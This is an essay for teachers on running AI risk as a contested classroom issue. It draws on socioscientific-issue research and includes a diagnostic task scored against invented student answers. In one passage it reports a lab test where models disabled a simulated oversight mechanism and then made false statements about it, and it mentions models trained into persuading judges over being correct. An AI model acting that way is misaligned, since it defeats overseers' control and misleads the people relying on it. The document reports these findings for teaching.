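# Teaching AI Risk as a Contested Issue: What Research on Socioscientific Controversies Supports

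## Socioscientific issues, AI risk and calibrated judgment

A socioscientific issue (SSI) is a contested public question that depends on values and policy choices as well as science. Climate policy is the most familiar example. Scientists have established that the Earth has warmed over the past century, mainly because of greenhouse gases from human activity. But whether a country should close its coal plants by a certain date also depends on what the closures would cost, who would pay, how much people alive now owe to people born later, and what voters will accept. People who agree on the science can therefore disagree about the closures. Education researchers use the term "informal reasoning" for forming and defending a position on a question with no single provable answer.

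Johnson's *Reasoning about Socioscientific Issues*, a teachers' guide from the US National Center for Science Education, gives a quick test. A question about a science topic is a socioscientific issue if it can be phrased as "Should we…", because science alone cannot determine what people should do. Taken literally, the test is too broad, since "Should we repeat the measurement?" also passes, but the idea behind it is right. Johnson's current examples include vaccination policy, genetic testing and applications of artificial intelligence.

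Dana Zeidler, one of the researchers who built the field, gives a fuller description with four characteristics. First, the problem is personally relevant, controversial and ill-structured, and students need scientific evidence to reason about it. Second, the topic has social consequences, so students have to discuss, debate and argue. Third, it has an ethical side, stated or unstated, that calls for moral reasoning. Fourth, the long-term goal of the teaching is to form virtue and character. This last one is a goal of schooling rather than a property of the issue, and a teacher could accept the other three without it.

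*Preservice Biology Teachers' Socioscientific Argumentation*, a study of trainee teachers arguing about compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, distinguishes two sources of difficulty in ill-structured issues. These issues draw on several fields at once, such as science, ethics and politics, and people have to weigh arguments for and against each position. A student can handle one difficulty but miss the other, for instance by listing pros and cons that are all medical.

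### From science-technology-society to SSI

Teaching of this kind began under the name science-technology-society (STS) education. Aikenhead (2005), in *Research into STS Science Education*, traces it to environmentalism, the sociology of science, and the complaint that ordinary school science prepared a small minority for university courses and gave everyone else little they could use. STS teachers, with that majority in mind, taught how scientists interact and how science and society affect each other, so that students could later deal capably with experts. In the studies Aikenhead collected, when teachers cut back on standard content to make room for the history or social side of science, students scored about the same on standardised science tests, and occasionally better.

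By the early 2000s some researchers had grown impatient with STS. Sadler, Simmons and colleagues (2005), in *Beyond STS*, a paper that Zeidler co-wrote, objected that STS as usually practised had no coherent account of how children develop, either in their moral character or in their grasp of what knowledge is. SSI teaching kept the public controversies and put the student's own moral reasoning at the centre. (Zeidler later allowed that he and his colleagues had been critical of STS "perhaps to a fault".)

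The aims were still rather vague, and Sadler, Barab and Scott (2007), in *What Do Students Gain by Engaging in Socioscientific Inquiry?*, tried to turn them into something a teacher could look for in a student's answers. They picked out four practices:

- recognising that the issue is complex
- examining it from several perspectives
- appreciating that inquiry into it is still going on
- being sceptical of information that may be biased

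A systematic review published by a Swedish team in *Science & Education* in 2024 shows most clearly how schools have taught socioscientific issues. The team screened 5,183 articles and kept 157 studies of teaching in primary and secondary schools, covering 1997 to 2021 and 30 countries. The environment and sustainable development came up in 107 studies and health and technology in 75, with some overlap. Topics in these two areas included climate change, biodiversity, pollution, land and water use, biotechnology and medicine, food, chemicals, and radiation. AI is not among the review's categories. Group discussion was the main teaching method, used in more than 100 studies, while debate and role play appeared in around one in four. The most common aim was informed decision-making, followed by ordinary science content.

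These counts show which teaching methods researchers have tried, not how well they work, so the popularity of group discussion is no evidence that it works better than the alternatives. The reviewers did not compare the effects of different methods, they judged quality only by the standing of the journal, and 21 of the 157 studies did not describe the teaching method at all.

### AI alignment and the kinds of AI risk

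AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims and limits people intend. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, the system repeatedly produces outputs, and a procedure scores them and adjusts the system's internal settings. Training produces the behaviour that earned high scores, which may differ from the behaviour developers wanted.

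The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an AI agent (a program that takes actions with little human direction) trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. During training, going to that spot had earned the same score as getting the coin, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers had in mind. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Both results can be explained by a score that was an imperfect measure of the goal, without assuming that the AI had malice or any inner life.

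AI risk, meaning possible serious harm from AI, is broader than alignment. It includes misuse, where someone intends the harm. Criminals already use AI to write scams and to make sexual images of people without their consent. It also includes malfunction, which causes harm nobody intended. For example, when researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice.

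Loss of human control would mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impractical or impossible. Nobody has seen this happen, but researchers have seen some behaviours that might contribute to it. In one laboratory test, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, which is logical, but in a classroom it is better to teach it separately because the evidence is so different from the evidence on malfunctions such as bad medical advice.

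Finally, AI can cause harm through wider social change, even when it works as intended, because so many people use it. For example, employers might stop hiring beginners. In evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

A teacher who asks a class "How worried should we be about AI?" without separating these will get thirty answers to four different questions.

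### Calibration, hype and dismissal

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. If a student is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the claims she calls 80 percent likely turn out to be true. Hype is stating AI's abilities or dangers more strongly than the evidence allows, so it includes exaggerated warnings as well as exaggerated sales claims. Dismissal is rejecting a claim about AI's abilities or dangers without weighing the evidence for it.

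Both errors can occur in response to the same question about the same piece of news. In 2025 three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each released models with extra safeguards, partly out of concern that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models posed this risk. Suppose a class reads this and the teacher asks whether one of these models could have helped a beginner build such a weapon.

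One student says the companies have admitted that anyone can do it now. This is hype, because the companies did not admit that, and a beginner would still have to obtain and handle materials, an obstacle whose size is hard to assess. Her neighbour says that nobody has proved anything, so the whole story is marketing. This is dismissal, because a company that tests its model for a danger and cannot rule it out has learned something, and he ignores that information. He may be right that companies like to make their products sound powerful, but that would be a reason to examine the tests more closely, which he has not done.

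Suppose it later comes out that a chatbot did help somebody. The first student will have been right, but she was still claiming more than she knew when she spoke. Assessing calibration therefore requires a record of many answers, because a single answer provides little evidence of it.

Being well calibrated also sometimes means being nearly certain. It is close to certain that human activity is warming the planet, so a student who calls it fifty-fifty is as badly calibrated as one who is overconfident about another question. Similarly, criminals' use of AI for scams is well documented, and a student who hedges about it is poorly calibrated.

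### What AI risk shares with older controversies

The four practices that Sadler and colleagues describe apply to AI risk about as well as they apply to climate change, gene technology or nuclear power. The issue is complex because a rule that slows misuse may also slow medical research. People see it from different positions, and an illustrator who has lost commissions and a patient who gets a faster diagnosis both have a point. Inquiry is continuing, since much of the research is science in the making, whose conclusions experts still dispute. Many of the most vocal people have something to gain, as oil companies, seed companies and reactor builders did in earlier debates.

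So a teacher who has run a good unit on genetically modified food already knows a lot about how to run one on AI, but four differences affect lesson planning.

Experts agree less about AI risk than about climate change. Climate teachers can rely on a core of settled science, and the conflicts that Johnson describes come mostly from politics, economics and identity. There is no such core on loss of control of AI. Some experts think even human extinction is plausible, while others think a catastrophe of that kind is implausible.

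The evidence also changes within months. Between January and August 2025, the length of software and research tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human, rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Over much the same period, top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions by experts from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. Bengio and colleagues gave these figures to explain why a yearly report had become too slow, and by late 2026 the figures are old. They also point out that people get used to each advance so quickly that it becomes hard to keep a calibrated view of the pace. In the classroom, a claim like "AI cannot do this" therefore needs a date, unlike "burning coal warms the planet." A student who is well calibrated in September can be too dismissive by June because her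 views have stayed the same while AI has advanced.

Some harms from AI, such as scams and fake intimate images, are already here. For the risks that depend on future abilities, Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The contrast with climate change is partly one of degree, since much of its harm also lies in the future, but climate scientists have a long record of measurements to check their models against. A class on nuclear power can study Chernobyl, while loss of control has no comparable accident to study. Students can read that gap as reassurance or as what the world would look like before a first accident. Policymakers face the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": rules made early may be useless or even harmful, and waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

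The last difference is that AI developers hold much of the evidence. Interested parties have always supplied some of the facts in SSIs, but scientists outside the oil industry can measure carbon dioxide themselves. Outsiders have a much harder time studying AI. Developers know what data went into their models, what safety problems came up during development and how the models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so university researchers can rarely repeat the work. The companies also have internal systems that are more capable than any they have released. Even some of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from the companies' own security teams. A student who follows the usual rule of discounting what interested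 parties say will therefore discard much of the available evidence.

### How far the teaching research carries over

Most research on SSI teaching was done before AI risk became a classroom subject. The Swedish review's literature search closed in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to the public. Researchers have since begun to fill the gap on a small scale. Genç and Yenilmez Türkoğlu (2026), in *Middle School Students’ Stances, Justifications, and Argumentation Levels on Artificial Intelligence*, treated AI as an issue for students to argue about. Jennifer Higgs and her co-authors followed American high schoolers who discussed AI in an English class. UC Davis School of Education's *New Study Calls for a More Critical Approach to AI Education* summarises their concern that students are learning to use AI tools but not to question them.

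A trial in Taiwan comes closer to a test of teaching. In *高中生透過社會性科學議題探討人工智慧與其社會影響* (roughly, "High school students explore AI and its social impact through socioscientific issues"), 59 tenth-graders in two schools spent three weeks on AI in biotechnology. Their knowledge of AI improved significantly and their arguments became richer. Nearly half changed their position. The number who supported AI in crop breeding rose from 32 to 38. The number who opposed AI in medicine rose from 27 to 39, largely because students worried about misdiagnosis, responsibility and privacy.

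These results are encouraging for a short unit, but both classes took it, so there was no untaught class for comparison. A bigger limitation for teaching AI risk is that a change of position shows that students were thinking, but not that they ended up nearer the truth. A class that moves towards opposition may have learned to weigh the risk of misdiagnosis, or may only have become more frightened of it. The unit also dealt with farming and health care, not alignment or loss of control.

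Teachers of AI risk therefore mostly have to borrow from research on other issues, and how safely they can do so depends on the advice they borrow. Advice on how to run a discussion probably applies well, because students interrupt each other about chatbots much as they do about coal. Advice that relies on the teacher knowing what experts have concluded, as much climate teaching does, applies poorly to questions like loss of control, on which experts still disagree.

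## Finding out how students reason about contested issues

Before choosing a teaching method, a teacher needs to know how her students already reason when asked to take a position. Most of the evidence on student reasoning comes from questions about genetics, energy, climate and the pandemic, so she has to check whether it applies to her class.

Suppose a teacher asks whether an outside body should have to approve a powerful new AI system before a company releases it. One student compares the harm that approval might prevent with the delay it would cause. This is rationalistic reasoning, which works from stated reasons. Another student remembers her grandfather, who lost his savings to a phone scam that used a cloned voice, and wishes someone had stopped it. Her reasoning is emotive, which means it rests on empathy or sympathy. A third student says that machines nobody understands are just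 wrong. His reasoning is intuitive, an immediate reaction that he can't explain.

The labels come from Troy Sadler and Dana Zeidler, and they describe pieces of reasoning better than they describe people. Cebesoy (2021) interviewed 11 trainee science teachers about gene therapy for *Pre-service Science Teachers' Informal Reasoning Patterns and Risk Perceptions in SSI*, and found that some used a single pattern while others combined several. Emotive reasoning is not a defect, since the grandfather is a reminder that scams happen and harm particular people. It becomes a problem when students let sympathy for one person settle a question that affects many others, including patients who might be waiting for a treatment that an AI system helps to find.

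### One-sided arguments

Students are fairly good at giving reasons for their own side but much worse at giving counterarguments (reasons an opponent would give) and rebuttals (replies to those reasons). Piri and Yılmaz Tüzün (2025), in *Informal Reasoning Quality and Misconceptions in Middle School Students' Engagement*, found this difference among 549 eighth-graders who answered questions about global warming.

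In Wu and Tsai's *High School Students' Informal Reasoning on a Socio-scientific Issue* (2007), students who gave many supporting arguments did not necessarily give counterarguments or rebuttals. Counterarguments did seem to help students form rebuttals, since it is hard to answer an objection you haven't thought of. Sadler's *Informal reasoning regarding socioscientific issues* (2004) describes informal reasoning as both generating and evaluating positions. A student may write a long, fluent answer that generates positions without evaluating them.

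Adults do this too, even with time and help. In *Preservice Elementary Teachers' Socioscientific Reasoning During a Decision-Making Activity*, Ha, Park and Song (2022) asked 20 trainee primary teachers in South Korea to decide, in groups, when schools should reopen during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trainees had a lecture on viruses and immunity, a worksheet that directed them to five aspects of the problem, and discussions lasting one to five hours. They still tended to settle on an answer early and then pick evidence that suited it. As they read more, they often added conditions to their original claim to make it easier to defend.

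Adding conditions can improve a claim, and "reopen once cases have fallen for two weeks" is a better claim than "reopen". But a student can also add conditions to avoid conceding anything, so a teacher has to find out which the student is doing. The study had no comparison group, so the trainees might have been even more one-sided without the worksheet.

To decide an SSI, a student has to work out the options and criteria, choose a way to trade off the criteria, and look back at how the decision went. Most research covers the first step, but students also have trouble ranking criteria and finding a suitable way to combine them. In the approval example, a class can quickly list misuse, medical research, cost to small firms and who runs the approving body, then vote without anyone having said how much delay to medical research they would accept for a given cut in the chance of an attack.

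### What subject knowledge improves

The obvious remedy is to teach students more about the subject, and two studies of genetics suggest how much that helps. Sadler and Zeidler (2005), in *The Significance of Content Knowledge for Informal Reasoning Regarding Socioscientific Issues*, gave 269 undergraduates a genetics test and selected two groups of 15 with very different levels of knowledge. In interviews, these 30 students took positions on three gene therapy and three cloning scenarios, explained their reasons, and then gave counterpositions and rebuttals. Both groups used the same general patterns of reasoning, but the students who knew more genetics made fewer of the reasoning errors that the researchers had defined in advance and used more genetics in their arguments.

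Sadler and Fowler (2006), in *A threshold model of content knowledge transfer for socioscientific argumentation*, interviewed 45 people about similar scenarios: high school students whose knowledge of genetics varied, college students outside science who knew little, and science majors who knew a lot. They counted each person's justifications and rated their quality on a five-point scale. The science majors did better on both measures, but the other college students did no better than the high schoolers. All three groups mostly talked about the same social and moral themes, but the science majors often backed their claims with specific science.

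Sadler and Fowler take this as support for a threshold model, in which argument quality rises around two levels of knowledge rather than steadily with each fact learned. If they are right, a short lesson that leaves students between thresholds may not improve their arguments. But the evidence is rather weak, because science majors differ from other students in more than their knowledge of genetics. They also chose science and have had years of practice backing claims with data, which may explain some of their advantage.

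Both studies suggest that knowledge improves the reasons students give more than it changes what they care about. Piri and Yılmaz Tüzün add that eighth-graders who knew more about global warming also reasoned better about it. General scientific knowledge may also help people judge a speaker's credibility. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, only participants with greater scientific literacy considered whether a dissenter had relevant expertise or something to gain.

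Nobody has repeated the genetics study's design with AI as the topic. The equivalent of genetics knowledge is probably an understanding of how AI systems are trained. A student who understands this can explain why a system might pass its tests and then misbehave in a new setting, as the coin-collecting agent did, which gives her a better argument for outside testing. She still has to judge how much delay the testing is worth, so a lesson on neural networks probably won't settle the class's disagreement.

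### How bad and how likely

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a danger, the chance of it or the harm it would do. Specialists often need to separate the chance from the harm before combining them. *Educating about radiation risks in high schools* suggests that science class may be where students first encounter these specialist meanings. Yet 48 percent of 296 empirical publications on SSI teaching do not mention risk at all, so the best evidence on how people confuse likelihood with severity comes from outside schools.

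In *Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19*, about 95 percent of participants took "risk" to refer to the chance of symptoms severe enough to need hospital care. But 60 percent also took "at increased risk" to mean a higher chance of catching the virus, and those who did gave higher estimates of the chance of infection. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports a related error among professional weather forecasters in several Southeast Asian countries, who tended to put an event in a higher likelihood category when they judged its impact to be more severe. If professional forecasters have trouble separating likelihood from severity, fifteen-year-olds will probably need help to do so.

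Fear and values also influence how students judge risk. Cebesoy's trainee teachers judged the risk of gene therapy partly by its side effects and how severely it might affect society, but also by their morals and a general concern that came from fear.

This confusion is especially likely with loss of control of AI, because the worst outcome is about as bad as any could be and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. A student who says "it could wipe us out, so the risk is huge" has considered only how bad it would be. A classmate who says "that's very unlikely, so it isn't a risk" has made the opposite mistake. People wear seatbelts because a crash could be severe, even though one is unlikely on any given trip. The simplest check is to ask "How likely?" and "How bad?" as two questions, with a separate space for each answer.

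### Whether knowledge deepens polarisation

Some teachers have heard a more worrying claim, that teaching people science and mathematics only makes them better at defending what their group believes. The claim comes largely from *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions and solved word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, whereas they should have been more worried if public doubt came from ignorance.

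The larger difference was between worldviews. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while people who favoured equality and collective provision rated it at 7.4. This gap was wider among people with higher science literacy and numeracy. As those scores rose, concern rose slightly among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and fell slightly among the hierarchical group (−0.12).

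Kahan and colleagues explained this by what people stand to lose. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose his friends at work, while his opinion has no measurable effect on the climate. He is better off believing what his colleagues believe, and the cleverer he is, the better he can find arguments for it. They offered this explanation provisionally, since it still needed to be tested in experiments. The correlation was also small. At −0.12, it accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in concern within the group, so most of the gap was there regardless of how much people knew.

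Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked at six issues in a large American survey. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, political or religious divisions were wider among people with more education or science knowledge, though not on every measure. The climate analysis had only 141 respondents. The study found no such pattern for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which have both been controversial but had not become part of America's wider political and religious conflicts. *Understanding factual belief polarization* also found that more education was associated with wider factual disagreement about climate change, but not about immigration.

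These surveys can't show why the gap widens. The best-known experiment on the cause, reported in Kahan, Peters and colleagues' *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), used a table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version of the problem. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The right comparison is between proportions. Crime rose in about 75 percent of the cities with gun control and about 84 percent of those without, so gun control looks better in these data. Many people instead compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

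In the original experiment, numerate people did better than others only when the right answer suited their politics. This looked like strong evidence for motivated reasoning, in which people use their abilities to reach the conclusion they want.

This result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that reproduced it, six papers that failed to and three with mixed findings. Defenders of the original had blamed the failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel on five political topics. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, but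 numeracy helped by the same amount whether it suited them or not. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

The original result also has a rival explanation, that people reason sensibly from different starting points. Suppose Ada thinks it 80 percent likely that a certain AI system can write a working computer virus, and Ben thinks it 20 percent likely. A test that is right two times in three then indicates that it can't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, Ada should drop to 67 percent and Ben to 11 percent. Both would have revised their estimates correctly, yet they would still be 56 points apart. An observer who saw only that Ada remained unconvinced might call her biased.

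Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that it is hard to separate these explanations with experiments like the gun-control one, because a result that offends someone's politics usually also contradicts what they already believed. In one of their two studies, 501 American adults rated the truth of 16 political statements, saw a "true" or "false" signal that they knew to be right two times in three, and then rated the statements again. Tappin and colleagues compared each person's new rating with the one Bayes' rule would give. People who did well on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian rating, and there was little sign that they erred more in their own party's favour. But a one-word signal of known reliability is much simpler than a newspaper article, and in real arguments people also disagree about which sources to trust.

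Even after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people already believed about each topic, matching someone's politics still made a difference of about 8 points. So some political bias in reading evidence seems to be real, at least on some topics, but the claim that able people are the most biased has failed its best test. We still don't know why the gap in the surveys widens with knowledge. Well-informed people on each side may simply have read more, and read different things.

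Teachers have little reason to withhold facts or statistics about AI for fear of hardening students' opinions. In *Contested science*, only 11.9 percent of participants became more extreme in their existing view after seeing evidence on climate change, and only 8.8 percent did after seeing evidence on nanotechnology. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a politically charged table like the gun-control one. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. A handout on AI incidents should therefore include the percentages, unless the lesson is meant to teach students to calculate them.

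All of these participants were adults, and none of the tables was about AI. If students' opinions about AI in a particular class don't yet follow political or religious lines, the findings on genetically modified food may apply to them better than the findings on climate change.

### Confidence without knowledge

Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that the gap may also widen because education makes people more confident whether or not they know the topic. Other research has found overconfidence among people who reject a scientific consensus. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* recounts that opponents of genetically modified food and of vaccines tend to know less of the relevant science but say they understand it.

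The evidence is mixed. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists about the safety of the food and the human causes of global warming. This result and the contrary evidence could both be true if strong supporters and strong opponents both feel well informed, while people in the middle are less sure of themselves.

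Experts have no consensus about loss of control of AI for students to reject, so teachers can't use this research to identify which students are wrong. But it is a reason to record students' certainty separately from their knowledge. A student who is certain of disaster and one who is certain that talk of disaster is all marketing may both have trouble explaining how an AI system is trained.

### A ten-minute diagnostic task

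The task below is meant for the start of a unit, before any teaching. Every student gets the same short fact card, so that the results depend less on who happens to follow AI news:

> In 2025, three leading AI companies released models with extra safeguards, partly because they could neither prove nor rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies keep many of their internal test results private.

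Students read for a minute, then answer three questions in writing. The teacher reveals the questions one at a time because a student who knows that a question about objections is coming may answer the first one differently.

1. Should an outside body have to approve a powerful new AI system before a company may release it? Give your reasons. (Four minutes)
2. What would a sensible person who disagrees with you say, and what would you reply? (Three minutes)
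3. Which factual claim does your answer depend on most? How sure are you that it is true, from 0 to 100 percent, and what would change your mind? (Two minutes)

The teacher gives each answer four separate scores.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gives no facts | Uses facts, but misreports one or leaves the main point unsupported | Reports facts accurately and supports the main point with them |
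| Values | Doesn't say what matters | Says what matters, but not what it would cost | Says what matters more than what, and accepts the cost |
| Counterargument | Gives no objection | Gives an objection but brushes it aside | Gives an objection opponents would recognise as theirs, and answers it |
| Confidence | Gives no figure, or one far out of line with the support | Gives a figure that roughly fits the support | Gives a figure that fits, and says what would change it |

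Here is an invented answer from a student called Ines:

> Yes definitely. The companies have admitted their AI can make biological weapons and millions of people could die. They only care about money so they won't stop on their own. Also AI gets better every month so soon it'll be too late. You can't let companies do whatever they want with something that could kill everyone.
>
> They would say AI is good for the economy but that doesn't matter if we're all dead.
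>
> That AI can make biological weapons. 100%, it was on the card.

Ines gets 1 for evidence, because she used the card but turned "neither prove nor rule out" into an admission. She gets 1 for values, because she clearly puts lives first but never mentions the possible downsides of approval. She gets 1 for the objection, because she raises a real one but brushes it aside. She gets 0 for confidence, because she is certain of a claim that isn't on the card. She also writes much about how bad an attack would be and nothing about how likely it is.

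Callum, also invented, takes the other side:

> I'd say no, not yet. Not ruling it out isn't the same as saying it can do it. If approval takes a year, people who are ill could be waiting for a medicine the AI would have helped find, and I care about that more than a danger nobody has measured.
>
> Someone would say you can't undo it if it goes wrong once, and the companies are checking their own work. The second point is fair. I'd make them publish the tests instead of waiting for permission.
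>
> I'm assuming it would take about a year. I'm 60% sure, guessing from medicines. If it was only a few weeks, I'd probably say yes.

Callum reads the card correctly, but his main point depends on a delay he guessed, so he gets 1 for evidence. He gets 2 for values because he says what he would put first and accepts some danger in exchange. He gets 2 for the counterargument because he changed his proposal to meet the point about homework. The teacher should still ask him about the harm that can't be undone. He also gets 2 for confidence, though a stricter marker might think 60 percent is too high for a guess and give him 1.

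The scores must not depend on whether a student says yes or no. Ines could keep her position and write that nobody outside the companies can check what they have found, and that she would accept a few months' delay to medical research to lower the chance of irreversible harm. She could add that she is about 70 percent sure outside testers would catch what a company missed, but would reconsider if they had missed similar problems before. If she also answered an objection properly, she would get full marks.

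Nobody has tested this task or its scoring. Two teachers can start testing the scoring by marking the same ten papers separately and discussing any scores that differ. They should also keep the four scores separate, because a class that scores 0 for counterarguments needs different lessons from one that scores 0 for evidence.

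## Sorting AI risk questions into settled, open and value questions

After marking the diagnostic answers, a teacher has to decide which disagreements are worth the class's time. Ines wrote that the fact card said AI can make biological weapons, but she can correct that mistake by rereading the card, so the class doesn't need to discuss it. Ines and Callum also disagree about whether protection from a possible attack is worth a delay to new medicines. The answer depends on their values, so the teacher can't mark either one as correct. Other questions, such as whether people could lose control of AI, have a correct answer that nobody knows yet.

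A settled question is a factual question that the evidence has answered. An open question is a factual question on which reasonable, informed people can still disagree. A value question is about what matters or what people should do, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Most public controversies mix all three kinds, so a teacher has to sort individual questions rather than whole topics.

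Diana Hess, who has studied how American high school teachers handle political issues, told Kappan, a magazine for educators, that the human cause of climate change is settled, while the choice of policy is open. She calls it "inauthentic and problematic" to teach a settled question as an open one. This is easy to accept for climate change because most teachers can look up what scientists have concluded, but for AI they need a test of whether a question is settled.

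### Three tests for what to teach as controversial

The simplest is the behavioural test, under which a question is controversial if a number of people actually disagree about it. The philosopher Robert Dearden rejected this test in 1981, for reasons that Anders and Shudak (2016) recount in *Criteria for Controversy*. Children argue about capital cities, although the answers are well established, and if groundless denial by some people were enough, even the shape of the Earth would be controversial. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, notes that the test would also make the Holocaust controversial, because a small number of people deny it happened. The same test would make nearly every question about AI controversial, because someone online disputes the answer.

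Dearden preferred the epistemic criterion, which Michael Hand defended in 2008. By this criterion, a teacher should treat a question as open when people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Hand argues that if schools exist to make students more rational, teachers should show them the evidence for a claim and encourage them to accept it only if the evidence is good enough. A teacher who presents a well-supported claim as an open question trains students to ignore evidence.

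Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, turns the criterion into a rough rule. A teacher teaches claims known to be true as true and tries to correct students who believe claims known to be false. If a claim is not known to be true or false but has enough support to be a live possibility, she teaches it as possibly true and makes sure students understand it, without trying to make them believe it.

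Hand applies the criterion to moral questions too, so some value questions are settled. For example, there is no reasonable case that it is acceptable to make a fake sexual image of a classmate. Staging a classroom debate on this is the same mistake as staging one on the shape of the Earth, and it does more harm.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as "contrary to reason". Petrovic points out that the criterion seems to need either a pure, objective reason or public standards that everyone shares, and that Hand should explain where such standards come from. Anders and Shudak add that people, especially students, rarely judge the evidence for themselves and rely on experts instead. Anders and Shudak would therefore call an issue controversial if it matters in students' lives and experts are disputing it.

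Their version is easier to use because few teachers can judge whether a claim about neural networks is contrary to reason, but most can find out whether specialists disagree about it. Its weakness is that the answer depends on who counts as a specialist, which is a serious problem for AI.

Philosophers still disagree about the epistemic criterion. Warnick and Smith objected in 2014 that its defenders overlook how many dimensions a controversy has. Tillson thinks Hand's two main arguments for the criterion fail, but keeps it for what he calls momentous claims, where believing something false does serious damage. Many claims about AI risk would qualify. Hand still defends his position in *Revisited* (2026).

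Under the political test, a moral question is open if the values of a liberal democracy, such as equality and personal freedom, do not imply an answer. Hand objects that schools should not only pass on public values but also equip students to evaluate them. He also thinks the test confuses teaching with law. A state needs limits on what it may force people to do, but a teacher who endorses a moral view is giving advice, which students can reject. Anders and Shudak use divorce to show how unstable the test's results are. As public morality changed, the test would have classed divorce as clearly wrong, then controversial, then clearly acceptable. Because the test was made for moral questions, it also cannot help with factual questions about AI, such as whether developers can keep control of a very capable system.

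Hess and her co-author Paula McAvoy use a political variant, under which an issue is open if it appears on ballots, in courts or in legislatures. They discuss a teacher, Joel Kushner, whose class deliberated on whether US military intelligence should use torture in interrogations. He realised afterwards that his choice of materials had steered the students towards opposing it. Hess and McAvoy thought he was wrong to steer them after presenting the question as open, whatever the right answer was. A teacher of AI risk can easily do the same by presenting a question as open and then handing out articles from only one camp.

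None of these tests works alone. For factual claims about AI, the epistemic criterion is the best guide, and disagreement among specialists is the main evidence that reasonable people can differ. For value questions, the political test is a useful second check. If an answer would deny some people equal standing, a teacher should not present it as one option among several.

### How questions change status

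The Norwegian science educator Stein Dankert Kolstø argues that students need to know the difference between settled science and science in the making. School science is mostly settled, so a student who sees researchers arguing in public for the first time may conclude that the researchers are incompetent or corrupt, when the disagreement may just be a normal part of research.

One topic usually contains both settled science and science in the making. It is settled that sea levels are rising, but how quickly they will rise is still uncertain. Similarly, experiments such as the one with the coin-collecting agent have shown that training can produce a goal the developers did not intend, but whether far more capable systems would acquire goals that endanger people is still an open question.

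Open questions also differ in what would resolve them. Dearden distinguished four sources of controversy, which he thought became progressively harder to resolve, and AI supplies examples of all of them:

- There is too little evidence, as with AI's effect on jobs for beginners.
- People weigh the same considerations differently, as Ines and Callum do with attacks and medicines.
- People disagree about which considerations count at all, such as whether an AI system could have a welfare of its own.
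- People bring different pictures of the world, such as AI as a tool and AI as something more like a new species.

Better data will help answer questions about jobs, but it won't settle how Ines and Callum should trade lives against lives. When a discussion stalls, it can help to ask which kind of question the class is stuck on.

Hess also stresses that questions move between open and closed, which she calls "tipping". Changes in either evidence or politics can cause this, but under the epistemic criterion only evidence should count. For example, a new poll or a senator's speech does not reopen the question of what causes global warming.

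Questions about what AI systems can do move from open to settled especially fast. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that AI systems have shown enough ability to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. A worksheet that listed this as an open question would have gone out of date within a school year. Questions about whether AI will stay under human control have moved much less toward an answer, because a higher test score does not show what a system would do with more freedom.

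### False balance in climate teaching

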